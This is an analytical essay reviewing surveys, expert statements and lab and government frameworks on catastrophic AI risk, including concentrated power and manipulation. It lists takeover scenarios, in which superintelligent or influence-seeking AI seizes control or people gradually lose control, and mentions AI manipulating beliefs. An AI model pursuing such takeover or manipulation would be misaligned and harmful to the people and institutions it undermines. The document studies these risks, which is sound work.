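Researchers who ignored the invitation may think differently from those who responded. As a made-up example, if only a quarter of them would have given a probability of at least 10%, the share among all invited researchers would be about 28%. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such bias in the 2023 survey and found none large enough to matter much. They had described the survey vaguely in the invitations so that people's views about risk wouldn't affect whether they took part.

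The bias could go either way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who come to hear about AI's dangers are likely to be more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard almost the same extinction question, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies publish less than they used to.

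Some respondents objected to the questions. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said he regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He thought such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

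Van Erven's complaint is a fair criticism of the numbers. A respondent who answers 10% might be thinking of an engineered virus, a war or a slow loss of influence, and each would call for different action. But it doesn't explain why so many researchers gave answers above zero.

Portfolio mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% gave existential risk as their main one. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about something that is already happening.

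Researchers also disagree about what to do. In December 2024, 34% said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it progressed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but feeling more optimistic about slower progress is not the same as favouring a slowdown.

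### Which catastrophe specialists expect

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed a narrower group, researchers in AI safety and governance. They sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 of them in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say what kind it was. Their definition of existential catastrophe was close to Bostrom's, since it included futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

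Respondents divided 100% among five scenarios and an "other" category:

- a single superintelligent system takes over;
- people gradually lose control as AI pursues targets that are easy to measure instead of what they value;
- AI systems that seek influence eventually seize control;
- AI leads to a war that ends in catastrophe;
- someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, and these don't. The means, which do add up to 100%, were 15–18% for each scenario and 25% for "other".

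These figures are shares of the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, not the probability that each scenario will happen. If that overall chance were 10%, a scenario with a 12.5% share would have a probability of about 1.3%.

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The median respondent rated their own confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

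The median respondent gave the three scenarios in which AI takes control a combined share of 50%. The rest went to war, misuse and "other", so even in 2020 specialists didn't think existential risk came only from AI taking control. The survey is less helpful about concentrated power, because misuse would include both a dictator who used AI to make his rule permanent and a terrorist with an engineered virus. Manipulation wasn't a separate scenario. The answers also predate ChatGPT, and 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field.

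### A panel that graded 24 risks

The most relevant recent survey covered concentrated power and false information separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030. The survey ran for three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

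On average, the experts estimated an 18% chance that concentrated power would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The estimate was 12.8% for false or misleading information and 21.5%, the highest, for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes skill at persuasion and manipulation. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for concentrated power fell to 11%. One participant called concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

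The threshold for "catastrophic" here is much lower than for "existential". A risk qualified if it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or harmed society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy or authoritarian lock-in. A $100 billion loss is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Lock-in, by contrast, could be one of the worst things ever to happen. An expert who gave 18% might have had either in mind, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

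Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a higher threshold, about 800 million deaths, and produced very different estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The tournaments also had different participants, but much of the gap probably comes from the higher threshold.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the estimate for concentrated power came from people who had chosen to study it. All the experts could answer a separate question about their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, followed by concentrated power at 24% and disinformation at 22%. Specialists in other fields evidently take concentrated power seriously too, although this question again measures concern rather than probability.

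### What the public thinks

In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told the polling firm YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). An earlier American survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), found that 47.9% of respondents agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

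These answers may not reflect a settled belief. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who really thought a product would probably kill her children would be unlikely to use it for everyday tasks. "Somewhat likely" can also mean little more than "I wouldn't rule it out".

Van Erven's worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

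People who read the items about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Reading them didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

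This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and it can't show whether talk of extinction diverts legislators' time or research funding, which are limited even when concern isn't. A parliament that passes only one AI bill and devotes it to superintelligence may leave deepfakes unaddressed, even if every member cares about both.

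Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. They probably gave a high score to anything that sounded very bad, rather than believing that misinformation matters about as much as human extinction. If so, an ordinary rating scale can't distinguish extinction from serious harms that people would survive.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning organisations, argue that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action. They found that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. People may therefore be most willing to organise against these nearer harms, which are also the easiest to repair.

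### What individual experts say

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, then put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

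Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a still higher estimate, comparing humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series of video interviews in which he said this. The organisation behind the series admits that its interviewees aren't representative, since it approached people it knew, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

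These people know the technology unusually well, and some are criticising their own employers. But they work in the same few companies and read one another's arguments, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. In the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. Persuasion is one of his reasons, since he thinks AI could cause complete chaos just by talking to people.

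Hinton also told the Financial Times in 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. He blamed the economic system for this rather than AI. On his account, this poverty would come from machines that do what their owners want, not from the uncontrollable machines that could cause extinction. Different laws or taxes could therefore prevent it without making the machines any safer.

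Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connects the two kinds of harm more closely, although his January 2026 essay treated the seizure of power and economic disruption as separate dangers. He argued that a government could use autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and personalised propaganda to make its rule very hard to overthrow. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also included democracies and AI companies among those who might abuse such power.

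Amodei worried that fortunes could become large enough to distort politics. He argued that democracy depends partly on the economy needing ordinary people, and that it might stop working if the economy no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument, though Amodei himself stands to become one of the people with too much power. His interests also complicate his case for keeping democracies ahead in AI, since his company would profit if they stayed ahead.

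David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and hand over more power as it automates more of the economy. In his account, people could lose control this way without a dictator or a rebellious machine. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, think people will keep enough control to prevent this. They and Krueger disagree about how institutions will behave, a subject on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

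### What laboratories and governments count as severe

Companies and governments have to decide in advance which risks justify delaying or restricting a model, so their documents use more precise definitions than most surveys do. These institutions don't agree on whether manipulation is among the gravest risks.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of the company's attempt to measure this ability.

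OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had tracked it alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The company left persuasion to its usage rules and misuse investigations, and said that many of the problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions.

The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. To be tracked, a risk also has to be plausible, measurable, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition is unusual because it takes into account whether the harm can be reversed. Persuasion fits this condition badly, since one conversation does no instant damage and most of its effect fades within months.

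The definition of severe harm leaves out some irreversible outcomes. Suppose AI helped a small group gain permanent control of a rich country over 15 years, without killing anyone or shrinking the economy. This would be irremediable, but it wouldn't count as severe, because the definition covers only casualties and money. This outcome might well meet the threshold that Saeri and colleagues used, which includes authoritarian lock-in.

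The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess in their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, which could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. Under the code, a risk doesn't have to cause deaths to count as severe. But signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk, so two of them could judge the same model differently.

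The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence to inform governments but doesn't bind anyone. It classes manipulation under malicious use, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks. It sets no level at which a harm becomes unacceptable.

| Document | Treatment of manipulation | What would count as severe |
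|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | A threshold for a model's abilities | Large, systematic changes in belief or behaviour that lead to severe harm |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Not tracked | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | One of four risks to assess | Distorted beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among key decision-makers |
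| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A form of malicious use | No set level |

All of these documents cover harms short of existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition, though humanity would recover. A company can therefore class a risk as severe without claiming that it threatens humanity's future, and leaving a risk out doesn't necessarily mean that the company considers it harmless.

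### Harm spread over many systems

Thresholds for a model's abilities work best when a single model could do the damage. If a model can help an amateur make a deadly virus, its developer can discover this before release and add safeguards. Only the developer can do so in time.

Manipulation can cause harm without any model being unusually good at it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has to act if its assistant would mislead more than 20 million people about an election. If eight companies' assistants each mislead a different 5 million people, they mislead 40 million in total, twice the threshold, but no company has to act. Competition doesn't necessarily solve this, since models from different companies can lean the same way, as they did when the Oxford researchers asked them to rewrite social media posts.

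Concentrated power is even harder to detect by testing a model. If a company sold a very capable model to anyone who wanted it, then withdrew it and supplied only one country's interior ministry, the model would get the same score on any test because its abilities would be the same. But the move would change who controls the model and whether anyone else has something comparable. Lost wages raise a similar problem, because thousands of products from hundreds of firms might each replace a few workers.

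OpenAI is therefore right that persuasion needs solutions beyond a single company. But its argument supports having someone else track the risk, not leaving it untracked. A regulator could gather information that no single company has, for instance by testing all the main assistants on the same political questions every few months, or recording how much of the most capable AI each government and company controls. Vredenburgh's proposed stress tests of whole social systems would go further, but they would need a definition of failure, and the existing documents don't agree on one.
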